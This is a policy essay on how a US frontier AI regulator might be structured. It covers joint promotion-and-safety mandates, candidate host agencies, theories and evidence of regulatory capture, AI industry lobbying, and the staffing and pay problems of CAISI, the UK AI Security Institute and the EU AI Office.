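Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored almost the same on both (49.0 on regulation and 48.2 on the rest). This does not fit the usual view that such agencies sacrifice policing to promotion. Combining the jobs seems to have been associated with poor performance on both. Staff at the combined agencies were less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's priorities, but this explained only about 14 percent of the performance gap.

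The figures need some caution because "other work" includes research and grants as well as promotion, and because the budget office gave higher scores to agencies with conservative leanings. Congress may also give several missions to agencies that already have difficult problems. In a later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan found that agencies with more programs did worse largely because they had to take conflicting stances toward the same people. An agency that both promotes and polices an industry has this problem.

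### What a safety-only regulator can neglect

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had no duty to promote nuclear power since 1975, and critics now accuse it of being too strict. It authorized construction of no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for approval of one design.

The long gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, building costs soared, and for most of those years hardly anyone applied. The two reactors the NRC finally approved in 2012, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

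Still, the NRC's critics are right about its incentives. Congress will hold hearings about the NRC if a reactor melts down, but nobody will blame the agency for the deaths from pollution when a utility burns coal because a reactor took too long to license. The unmeasured goal is now the benefit the public would have received from nuclear power.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a new model would bring $500 million in benefits and has a one in 2,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $50 million, so releasing the model is worth $450 million to the public on average. A regulator who would be blamed for the disaster but get no credit for the benefits has a strong incentive to refuse. Giving that regulator some responsibility for the industry's success would give it a reason to weigh the benefits lost by refusing.

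This argument for a joint mission is probably weaker for AI than for nuclear power or drugs, because frontier developers can make sure that officials hear about the benefits of their models. People who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it exists, but when the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026, the company objected the same night and a customer went to court. The future victims of an AI accident cannot speak up for themselves.

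Congress tried a middle course for the NRC in the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that it will regulate efficiently and will not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. The commission has to avoid obstacles that do little for safety, but it does not have to get any particular number of reactors built.

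President Trump went further with an executive order in May 2025. He told the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider the scientific basis of its radiation limits, and to rewrite its regulations. The order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. Three weeks later he fired one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

The act asks the commission to weigh benefits, while the order pushes it toward a target that is easy to measure. A reviewer who has doubts about a reactor in the seventeenth month of review will face the same kind of pressure as FDA drug reviewers who had deadlines. Congress could avoid this with frontier AI by requiring the regulator to explain in writing what the public would lose from each refusal, without making the regulator responsible for the industry's growth.

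Joint missions have another advantage when the work overlaps. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency can do better than two, even with competing goals, if the tasks need close coordination. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, some members of Congress wanted to stop the Federal Reserve from supervising banks because they thought monetary policy distracted it. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, replied that examining banks gave it information it needed for its other work. Congress left supervision at the Fed, added a vice chairman to oversee it, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

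An AI agency has a similar overlap. Engineers who help a developer fix a flaw before release learn how its models fail, and that knowledge would be useful to an inspector. But developers may tell the engineers less if they know the inspectors work for the same agency.

### Where could an AI regulator go?

Any existing department that took on frontier AI would already have a mission, and its leaders would still be accountable for that mission first. The table lists the main candidates.

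| Host | What it does now | What it would tend to neglect | What it would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Promotes business and exports; sets technical standards; controls sensitive exports | Dangers from products that sell well abroad | CAISI's testers and their contacts with developers |
| Energy | Runs national laboratories and nuclear weapons work; funds energy research | Harms outside science, weapons and energy | Supercomputers and scientists with security clearances |
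| Treasury | Manages taxes, federal debt, sanctions and financial stability | Dangers that do not show up in markets | Bank examiners and experience of enforcing sanctions |
| SEC | Protects investors and helps companies raise capital | Harm to people who own no shares | Long experience of supervising private rule-making bodies |
| NSA | Spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems | Flaws that are useful for spying; dangers unrelated to security | Expert hackers and secure facilities |
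| New agency | Nothing yet | The benefits of models it delays | A single mission and no old habits |

Thomas compared most of these. He thinks the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and the arrangements for handling secrets that it would need to test models for cyber or biological dangers, and that the Treasury is too far from the technology. Both would also have to worry about AI share prices, which could fall within minutes if the regulator suspended a leading model, long before anyone knew whether the suspension had prevented an attack.

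The NSA's two jobs have already come into conflict. For years it kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it was using to break into foreign computers. It told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its hacking tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many users had not installed it by May, when attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry software around the world and disrupted British hospitals. An NSA that regulated AI would face a similar choice whenever a test showed that a model could find new flaws. Keeping the flaws secret would give the agency immediate, measurable intelligence gains, while the harm to everyone else would be uncertain and might come years later.

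The Department of Energy inherited the promotional half of the old Atomic Energy Commission, and Thomas doubts that it has a regulator's culture. The department also regulated its own nuclear weapons plants, with poor results. In 1989 federal agents raided its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado to investigate environmental crimes. Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee the weapons plants from outside. The board can only make recommendations, but the secretary of energy must say publicly whether the department accepts them. The board resembles the weaker of Biber's two kinds of outside check.

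Commerce has the strongest practical case for housing the regulator because CAISI is already there, although the department cut "safety" from the unit's name in 2025. Thomas concedes that Commerce leans toward industry but thinks it at least has no single dominant culture. A president of either party will want strong export figures, so the pressure to favor exports, which are measurable, would remain after an election.

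He would divide CAISI to reduce the problem. A new supervisor inside Commerce but outside NIST, the department's standards agency, would test models before release. NIST would keep the work on standards and on foreign models. Commerce made a similar split in 1987, when it moved export controls out of the office that promoted exports and into a separate bureau. But both still answered to the same secretary, which is what Graham and Reilly disliked about the offshore reforms.

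Congress could keep the regulator in the Commerce Department and still add an outside check. A small independent board could see the test results and publish recommendations, with secret details removed, and the secretary would have to answer each one by a deadline. The board could not block a model, so it would cause much less delay than a veto. But a secretary who put exports first would have to reject the board's warning publicly, before anyone knew whether it was right.

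A new agency would have no export figures to protect, so it would need less of this kind of oversight. It would be more likely to repeat the NRC's mistakes if Congress made preventing disasters its only job. Its founders would also have to choose between starting with no testers and taking CAISI's staff, along with some of Commerce's habits, as the NRC inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's.

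## How do companies capture a regulator, and what prevents it?

A regulator that did not have to promote exports would have one less reason to be lenient with frontier developers. The developers could still offer money, information and jobs, and economists have long argued that such offers usually win regulators over.

In the best-known version of that argument, George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something industries demand and politicians supply. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors or fix prices. In return, the industry can give politicians votes and money. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

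Small groups tend to win because each member has more at stake. Suppose a rule moves $600 million a year from 100 million households to three companies. Each company gains $200 million and will readily pay lobbyists to defend the rule. Each household loses $6, which is hardly worth the time it would take to learn about the rule.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, but states set higher ones where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads mostly carried goods too far for trucks to compete.

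Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, argued in 1976 that no group would get everything it wanted. He imagined a regulator who sets a price, p, to win as much political support, M, as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as consumers pay more. The regulator's best price satisfies:

M_π × π′(p) = −M_p

The left side is the support gained from the industry when the price rises slightly, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so π′(p) is zero there. A small price cut from that point costs the industry almost nothing and pleases consumers, so the regulator sets the price below the monopoly level. By the same logic, an AI regulator might give safety groups whatever burdens developers least, such as published safety frameworks, and avoid delaying releases.

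Peltzman later moved further from Stigler. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large companies, which can better afford to comply. His examples are the FDA's requirements for new drugs and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law.

### How to tell whether a regulator is captured

Stigler thought that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects. But almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a harder test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

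1. give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for capture fails this test. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to grow friendlier to railroads with age. His letter proves only that a man with a stake in the outcome expected the commission to be captured.

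Early radio regulation is another doubtful case of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which stood to gain from the shortage. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe research that found no sign of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio makers, had supported the decision.

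A company's public support for regulation is weak evidence of its motives. The company may want stable rules, or share the public's fear of an accident. It may also want the law to require what it already does, which would raise its rivals' costs but not its own.

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to prove capture under this test. Anthropic asked for the removal of the proposed Frontier Model Division, and a committee removed it a few weeks later, which is good evidence of influence. To call it capture, a critic would also have to show that the division would have served the public better than the attorney general alone. A critic could reasonably argue this because the attorney general had no laboratory, but Anthropic could answer that a new office with wide discretion would have made poor rules.

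Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong. Suppose a regulator brings benefits B at a cost K, and capture wastes an amount C. Taking zero as the cutoff, capture is weak as long as:

B − K − C > 0

If B is $300 million, K is $100 million and C is $150 million, the regulator is still worth $50 million a year to the public, and Congress should repair it. If C is $250 million, the public would be better off without it, or with a replacement. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think that companies now more often try to weaken rules, which they call corrosive capture, than to use them against competitors.

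### What AI policy experts saw in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the companies' side is missing.

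| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. The majority feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it was happening. One thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

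Nobody suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of a future regulator until Anthropic made its requests over SB 1047 in July 2024. Anthropic went on to draft its own bill in 2026.

### Campaign money and lobbying

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry organizations had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Developers' disclosures to Congress show that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to about $3.1 million. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million in 2025.

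Much larger sums went into the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

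Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target in a congressional race. Legislators far from New York who see a fellow legislator face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor a bill, and researchers cannot count the bills that nobody introduced.

This money mostly reaches legislators, who decide a regulator's powers and budget. It shows that companies are trying to shape the law, which is only part of Carpenter and Moss's test. So far, the spending has not simply determined what the federal bills contain. The FRONTIER Act gained its power to suspend models in July 2026, in the middle of the campaign.

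### Information and shared outlook

A company can also influence a regulator by controlling what the regulator knows. Developers decide which test results to publish and which successes to show officials. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else and groups without engineers cannot follow.

A regulator can make industry-friendly decisions even when it is trying to serve the public. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter describe, argues that regulators of very complex industries have to get specialized information from the companies. The resulting rules may favor those companies and still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. If he is right, stricter ethics rules will not help much, and the regulator needs its own testers and legal access to the models.

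Officials may also come to share the companies' outlook without any bargain, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators listen more readily to people they admire, who seem like them, or who move in the same circles. The pool of outside advisers on AI has the same problem, because academics often depend on companies for funding and computing power. One expert recalled standing at an AI fairness conference with a small group of researchers, all critical of corporate influence, a large share of whom had at some point been affiliated with Google's DeepMind.

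Accusations of cultural capture are easy to make and hard to disprove. An engineer from a frontier developer who thinks a danger is exaggerated may have absorbed the company's view, or may know more than the critics. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if companies had deliberately spread the view for their own benefit and the public was worse off.

### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

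Officials who hope for a job in industry might go easy on future employers, or they might work harder to show how capable they are. Researchers have found evidence of both.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, cases handled by lawyers who later joined law firms defending clients against the SEC had tougher outcomes than other lawyers' cases, contrary to what we would expect if the revolving door made lawyers lenient. There were some signs of leniency, however, among lawyers based in Washington.

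Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found the opposite among federal patent examiners. Examiners who later went to work for a firm had granted it significantly more patents than they granted other applicants. They were also more generous to other potential employers, and the effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests the examiners had approved weaker ones.

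Bank regulators fit the first pattern better. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used published résumés to trace regulators' careers and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency, they would have hired more regulators when enforcement was slack. Perhaps banks wanted people who understood the rules.

Former officials can also sell access. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, although they knew as much about policy as before.

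The type of decision may explain much of the difference. An SEC lawyer who wins a hard case shows skill that a defense firm can sell. A patent examiner decides largely alone whether a company gets something valuable, and few outsiders check the decision. An official who decides alone whether a developer's safeguards are good enough would be in a similar position to the patent examiner. The regulator could reduce the temptation to favor a developer by having a second team repeat important tests and by moving staff between developers. Engineers who design tests for every company can do less to favor any one of them.

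### The race against a growing industry

Waiting to regulate may make all of these channels harder to control. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, describes a race between policymakers and a new industry. Policymakers learn which rules they need mostly by watching people use the technology, so they learn more as the industry grows. But growth also brings the industry money, employees, popular products and a presence in more electoral districts. By the time a policymaker knows what to do, the industry may be strong enough to block her. Callander points to the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

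His argument has no equations, but some invented numbers show how the race could go. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Years of waiting | Chance of knowing the right rule | Chance of passing it | Chance of a good law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The chance of passing a good law is highest in the third year, at 30 percent. Suppose Congress instead tries to create an agency in the first year, with a 90 percent chance of success, and lets the agency write the rule in the fifth. If the industry captures the agency half the time, the chance of a good rule is 45 percent. Creating the agency early is better than waiting until the third year to legislate, unless the industry would capture the agency more than two-thirds of the time.

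Callander favors a new agency dedicated to AI, partly because opponents usually need a supermajority in the Senate to undo one. He wonders how finance would differ if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. His point is weakened, though, because an early statute protects an agency's powers better than its funding. Republicans cut the bureau's funding limit in 2025 with a simple majority.

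Congress could start such an agency with modest powers, but the first statute should then set out how they will grow. An agency that has to return to Congress for each new power will face a stronger industry every time. The statute could let the agency demand documents and test models from the start, but delay a release only after publishing evidence that models had reached a stated level of danger.

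Expiry dates need similar care. Under the June draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill, CAISI's founding section would have expired after three years, so developers who wanted to end it would only have had to block its renewal. Congress could instead require a full review after three years but keep the powers in force unless it voted to end them. This would give legislators the same chance to learn while requiring the agency's opponents to win a vote to remove its powers.

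The industry does not gain strength every year, however. Congress tightened drug law in 1962 after thalidomide. In 1980, after reports of buried chemicals at Love Canal in New York, it passed a toxic waste law over the chemical industry's objections. David Moss and Mary Oey found that weak interests beat better-organized ones in three major cases after alarming press coverage. An industry can also split, as AI developers did over the midterms. Callander would welcome that, because rival companies tell legislators things that a united industry would keep quiet. Still, it would be reckless to rely on a disaster happening in time to prompt a law.

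### Conflict rules, advocates and outside checks

Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (*Texas Law Review*, 2010) argues that, when nearly all the pressure on an agency comes from one side, other features of its design matter at least as much as whether the president can fire its head. These include its funding, its rules on outside interests and later jobs, and its relations with other enforcers. Lawyers who worry about capture have usually concentrated on the president's power to fire.

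Conflict-of-interest rules are the simplest of these. Members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission may not work for a company that makes or sells consumer products, or own substantial stock in one. The board that oversees company auditors bars its former members from practicing before it for a year. Barkow concedes that strict limits can deter the experts an agency needs. She prefers to bar former officials from dealing with their old agency rather than from working in the industry, and to raise government pay where even that deters too many of them.

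The evidence on patent examiners supports such narrow rules, because the examiners favored particular employers. For AI, stock is probably the most urgent problem, since a tester who still owned shares in a developer could gain more from one favorable finding than from years of salary. Congress could require testers to sell those shares and bar them from testing their former employer's models for a fixed period.

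Barkow also wants state attorneys general to be able to enforce federal law. There are many of them, from both parties, so a company would struggle to win them all over. Before the 2008 financial crisis, federal bank regulators overrode state laws against predatory lending and then largely ignored federal consumer laws. States had been more active, bringing fraud cases against Countrywide and other lenders. The drawback is inconsistency, since an ambitious attorney general may sue over conduct the federal regulator has approved. Barkow would reduce that risk by naming one main enforcer and letting it intervene in other agencies' cases.

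A funded public advocate could represent the future victims of an accident. Daniel Schwarcz, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarize, found that consumer representatives work best when they have a clear shared purpose, expertise and public legitimacy. An AI advocate would therefore need technical staff and access to confidential test results. Without them, the advocate could only repeat general worries, which the regulator could safely ignore.

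Barkow's proposals are easier to build into a new agency than to impose on a captured one, because Congress may take years to act. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) suggests creating a body inside the executive branch to investigate agencies and document capture. He also considers requiring the executive to carry out that body's recommendations unless Congress formally objects. This would avoid waiting for Congress to act, but it would also give the president's subordinates the power to declare an agency captured and reorganize it.

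### When a cure for industry capture helps a president

Several remedies carry the same risk. For example, scholars disagree about whether White House review of an agency's rules reduces capture. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarize, that the reviewing office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. Barkow, relying partly on earlier work by Revesz and Bagley, thinks review usually adds to industry's influence, because presidents want support from powerful groups and the process is less open than the agency's. Her worry seems stronger for frontier AI, because a developer that failed to persuade the regulator's testers could ask the White House to overrule them or to restrict a rival.

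Ethics rules can backfire too. A ban on appointing anyone with industry experience would shrink the pool of qualified candidates and make it easier for a president to justify choosing loyalists. If the White House also decides who gets exemptions, it can excuse its friends and force out officials it dislikes. Career ethics officers should make those decisions and publish them.

Carpenter and Moss's test also works for partisan capture, with the president's party in place of the industry. An accuser would have to say what equal treatment required, show that decisions departed from it along political lines, and show that the White House intended and caused the departure. By that standard, the June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic is some evidence of unequal treatment but does not establish a political motive.

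A change in enforcement after an election does not by itself prove partisan capture. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the federal mine safety agency affected enforcement beyond the influence of the mining companies. Voters are entitled to choose a president whose administration will inspect mines more or less often, but it would be an abuse to inspect only the mines whose owners donated to the other party.

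Some safeguards protect against improper influence from both companies and presidents. Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons for each decision, explain why it treated similar models differently, and log every contact about a pending case, whether from a developer or the White House. Auditors who report to Congress could then compare the log and the confidential test results with the published reasons. They could ask the regulator to explain any difference without first proving why an official favored one company.

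## How can a regulator hire and keep people who understand frontier models?

Comparing a regulator's decisions with its test results is useful only if the tests were good. Good tests require people who know how developers train frontier models and how those models fail, and most of those people work for the developers. A top engineer might earn a fifth as much at a regulator bound by the ordinary federal salary cap. Some people will accept the lower pay, and political scientists have tried to work out what they want in return.

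### Why would an official become an expert?

The reformers who built the American civil service hoped that secure jobs would eventually produce neutral experts, who would advise politicians honestly and then carry out whatever the politicians decided. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) use a mathematical model to argue that secure jobs can help produce experts, but that the experts won't be neutral.

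The model has a legislature and an official. The result of a policy is:

y = x + ω

Here x is the rule the official chooses, and ω stands for circumstances that nobody knows without studying them, such as how dangerous a new kind of AI model really is. The legislature wants y to be as close to zero as possible. The game then runs as follows:

1. The legislature sets a limit, D, on the official's freedom. The official may choose any x between −D and D.
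2. The official decides whether to become an expert, at a personal cost c. An expert learns ω before choosing the rule, and anyone else has to guess.
3. The official chooses the rule.
4. The official decides whether to stay or to leave for a better-paid job. An official who wants to stay can do so with probability p, which measures job security.
5. The legislature sets a new limit for whoever now holds the job, and that person chooses a second rule.

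Some officials are "slackers", who care only about pay. Others are "zealots", a harsh word for officials who also care how the policy turns out. They want the result, y, to be somewhat above zero.

Slackers never become experts, because their pay doesn't depend on it and the knowledge is worth little in their next job. A zealot might, because knowledge lets her steer policy. Rearranged a little, the condition for her to make the effort is:

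g + p(b − s) > c

Suppose an official gives up c to become an expert and gains knowledge worth g to her in the first period. Her chance of being able to keep the job in the second period is p. If she stays, she expects policy to be better by b than under a replacement, but she gives up s in salary. If g is 4, b is 10, s is 3 and c is 9, she becomes an expert only when p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the legislature leaves experts so little freedom that b falls to 6, even a guaranteed job isn't enough. With b back at 10, raising her pay so that s falls to 1 lowers the job security she needs to about 56 percent.

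The legislature can gain from hiring an expert who pursues her own goal, provided that goal is close enough to its own. Suppose ω is equally likely to be 10 or −10. If the legislature fixes the rule at zero, it misses its target by 10 either way. Now suppose it sets D at 10 and hires an expert who wants y to be 3. When ω is 10, she chooses −7 and y is 3. When ω is −10, she wants to choose 13 but is limited to 10, so y is zero. The legislature now misses by 1.5 on average. If she had wanted y to be 20, the average miss would have been 10, and the legislature would have gained nothing from her expertise.

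Gailmard and Patty find only two stable outcomes. In one, nobody becomes an expert, and officials follow orders until they leave. In the other, which they call "politicized competence", the officials who care most about policy ("zealots") become experts and try to stay. This second outcome requires both job security and influence over policy. A zealot has no reason to stay in a secure job without influence, and she won't spend years becoming an expert if she could soon lose her job and the influence that comes with it.

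These results concern an imagined legislature, and they apply to skills that are worth more inside an agency than outside it. Much of what a frontier-model tester knows is valuable to any developer. A regulator will mostly hire such people already trained, so its harder problem is keeping them. But the job also teaches things that matter mainly to a regulator, such as how each company's safeguards failed in earlier tests and what evidence will hold up in court. Gailmard and Patty show that their results hold as long as some of the expertise is of this kind.

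Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) use a similar model to study pay and promotion. They conclude that an agency needs quite different personnel rules if its staff gain expertise that private employers want. This is a good reason not to give an AI regulator the standard civil-service rules on pay and promotion.

Politicized competence could be a serious problem in AI. Someone who gives up most of a million-dollar salary to test models for a regulator probably believes AI could cause a catastrophe, or that the United States must stay ahead of China. Either belief could affect how that person interprets an ambiguous result. Politicians who don't share the belief will also be slow to trust the agency and may give its staff less freedom, which drives away its experts.

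### Turnover at CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. The institute has never had a founding statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give it one.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, CAISI would still look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make voluntary agreements with developers. It would also pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI and argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This changed what staff who had joined to reduce risks from AI could achieve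 in their jobs.

CAISI continued testing, publishing an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and announcing wider testing agreements with developers in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

By then it had already had trouble with its leadership. In April the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to be director, and then dropped him. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, says the department changed its mind while Burns was still being hired. Axios says he was reportedly pushed out after four days on the job. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in its legal fight with the Defense Department, so politics is an obvious possible explanation, but nobody has shown that it was the reason.

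Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, and NIST's director was still filling in, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

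Paul Christiano, one of CAISI's best-known experts, stayed on in a reduced role, though some commentators counted him among that summer's departures. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and became the institute's head of AI safety under Biden. On September 9 he published a statement about joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's announcement says he remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI but will take no part in OpenAI-related matters or in any model evaluations, which are CAISI's main job.

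In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano writes that he sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, and that OpenAI could significantly reduce it if the company "rises to the occasion". This concern with influence fits Gailmard and Patty's theory, but they assume that the outside job offers more money and the government job offers more influence. An AI company may be able to offer more of both.

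The Associated Press also reports that the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year would pay for about 38 people at the top ordinary federal salary plus benefits, leaving nothing for computing.

Two former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring it more money and prominence. But if the White House makes the decisions, an engineer who cares about the results has less reason to stay. Those with moderate views would probably leave first, since people with stronger views have more to lose from letting someone else take over. That could leave a staff of people with strong views and people who don't much care.

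### Britain's institute recruits without legal powers

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the science and technology ministry. Like CAISI, it has no founding statute, and it can't make a developer hand over a model.

The UK AI Security Institute has recruited far better than its legal position would suggest. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who first led it as a taskforce, wrote that the ministry had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

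Special pay helped. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, £68,770 was ordinary salary and £76,230 was a "technical talent allowance", so the ministry could more than double an engineer's pay without changing the civil-service scales.

But £145,000 is about $190,000, slightly less than the $197,200 cap on most American federal salaries. London pay is generally lower than San Francisco pay, so the British offer is more competitive than it looks in dollars. Still, pay can't be the whole explanation. The institute also had about eight times CAISI's budget, according to the Associated Press, and it published research steadily. It kept working after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Its staff had some reason to expect that their work would continue and that ministers would read it.

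Its access to models is less secure. Several developers agreed to testing before release at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading ones had not yet allowed it. Access had improved by late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A developer can still decide how long the testers get and how much they see, and may restrict both after an embarrassing report.

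### The European Union has the powers and fewer specialists

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in January 2024. The office is part of the Commission's digital-policy department. Its job includes enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are stricter for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so until then the Commission can enforce the rules only on newer models.

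The Commission put the office's headcount at more than 125 in 2025, but that includes lawyers, economists, policy officers and administrators. Only one of the office's units specializes in the safety of the most advanced models, so the total is a poor guide to how many staff could test one.

EU employment rules make it harder to hire and keep specialists. The AI Office has hired technology specialists as contract agents, who can normally stay at the Commission for no more than six years. Contract agents must also be EU citizens, which rules out most researchers in London and San Francisco unless the Commission makes an exception. The Commission partly makes up for this with outside help. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical work on AI safety, and the AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to a dangerous model.

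The office is also less independent than its powers suggest. Its head answers to senior Commission officials, who also want to build up a European AI industry. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and a large fine on an American developer could become part of those negotiations. An engineer who finds a serious flaw in a model may see the case stall for reasons unrelated to the model.

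| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Department's decision, following a presidential order | Government decision | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act |
| Power over developers | None | None | Demand documents, evaluate, restrict, fine |
| Staff | Small, with no permanent director in November 2026 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 of all kinds in 2025 |
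| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | Mostly capped at $197,200 in 2026 | Civil-service salary plus an allowance | EU staff scales |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal right to evaluate |

Three bodies are too few to prove much, but legal powers clearly aren't necessary to attract experts, since the British institute did so without any.

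### Pay and length of service

The best American precedent for special pay is the SEC. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, many for better-paid jobs. In January 2002 Congress let it pay more than the ordinary federal scales, and turnover fell. The stock market had also crashed by then, so there were fewer Wall Street jobs to leave for.

An AI regulator can't match developers' pay. The June draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill caps salaries at the vice president's, which is less than a third of what Thomas takes as the going rate for a top engineer. A higher ceiling would still help, because people who want the job but have a mortgage could afford to take it. It is also unlikely to cause the problem Gailmard and Patty warn about, in which government pays so well that the slackers stay too.

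Fixed-term posts attract people who would like to work in government for a few years rather than a whole career. But if a new tester needs six months to learn the job, an agency that hires everyone for two years spends a quarter of its staff time on learning, compared with a tenth if it hires them for five. Short terms also weaken the incentive to learn anything useful only at the agency, and an official in her last year will be thinking about her next employer. An agency could offer renewable five-year terms to most testers and keep two-year posts for rare skills.

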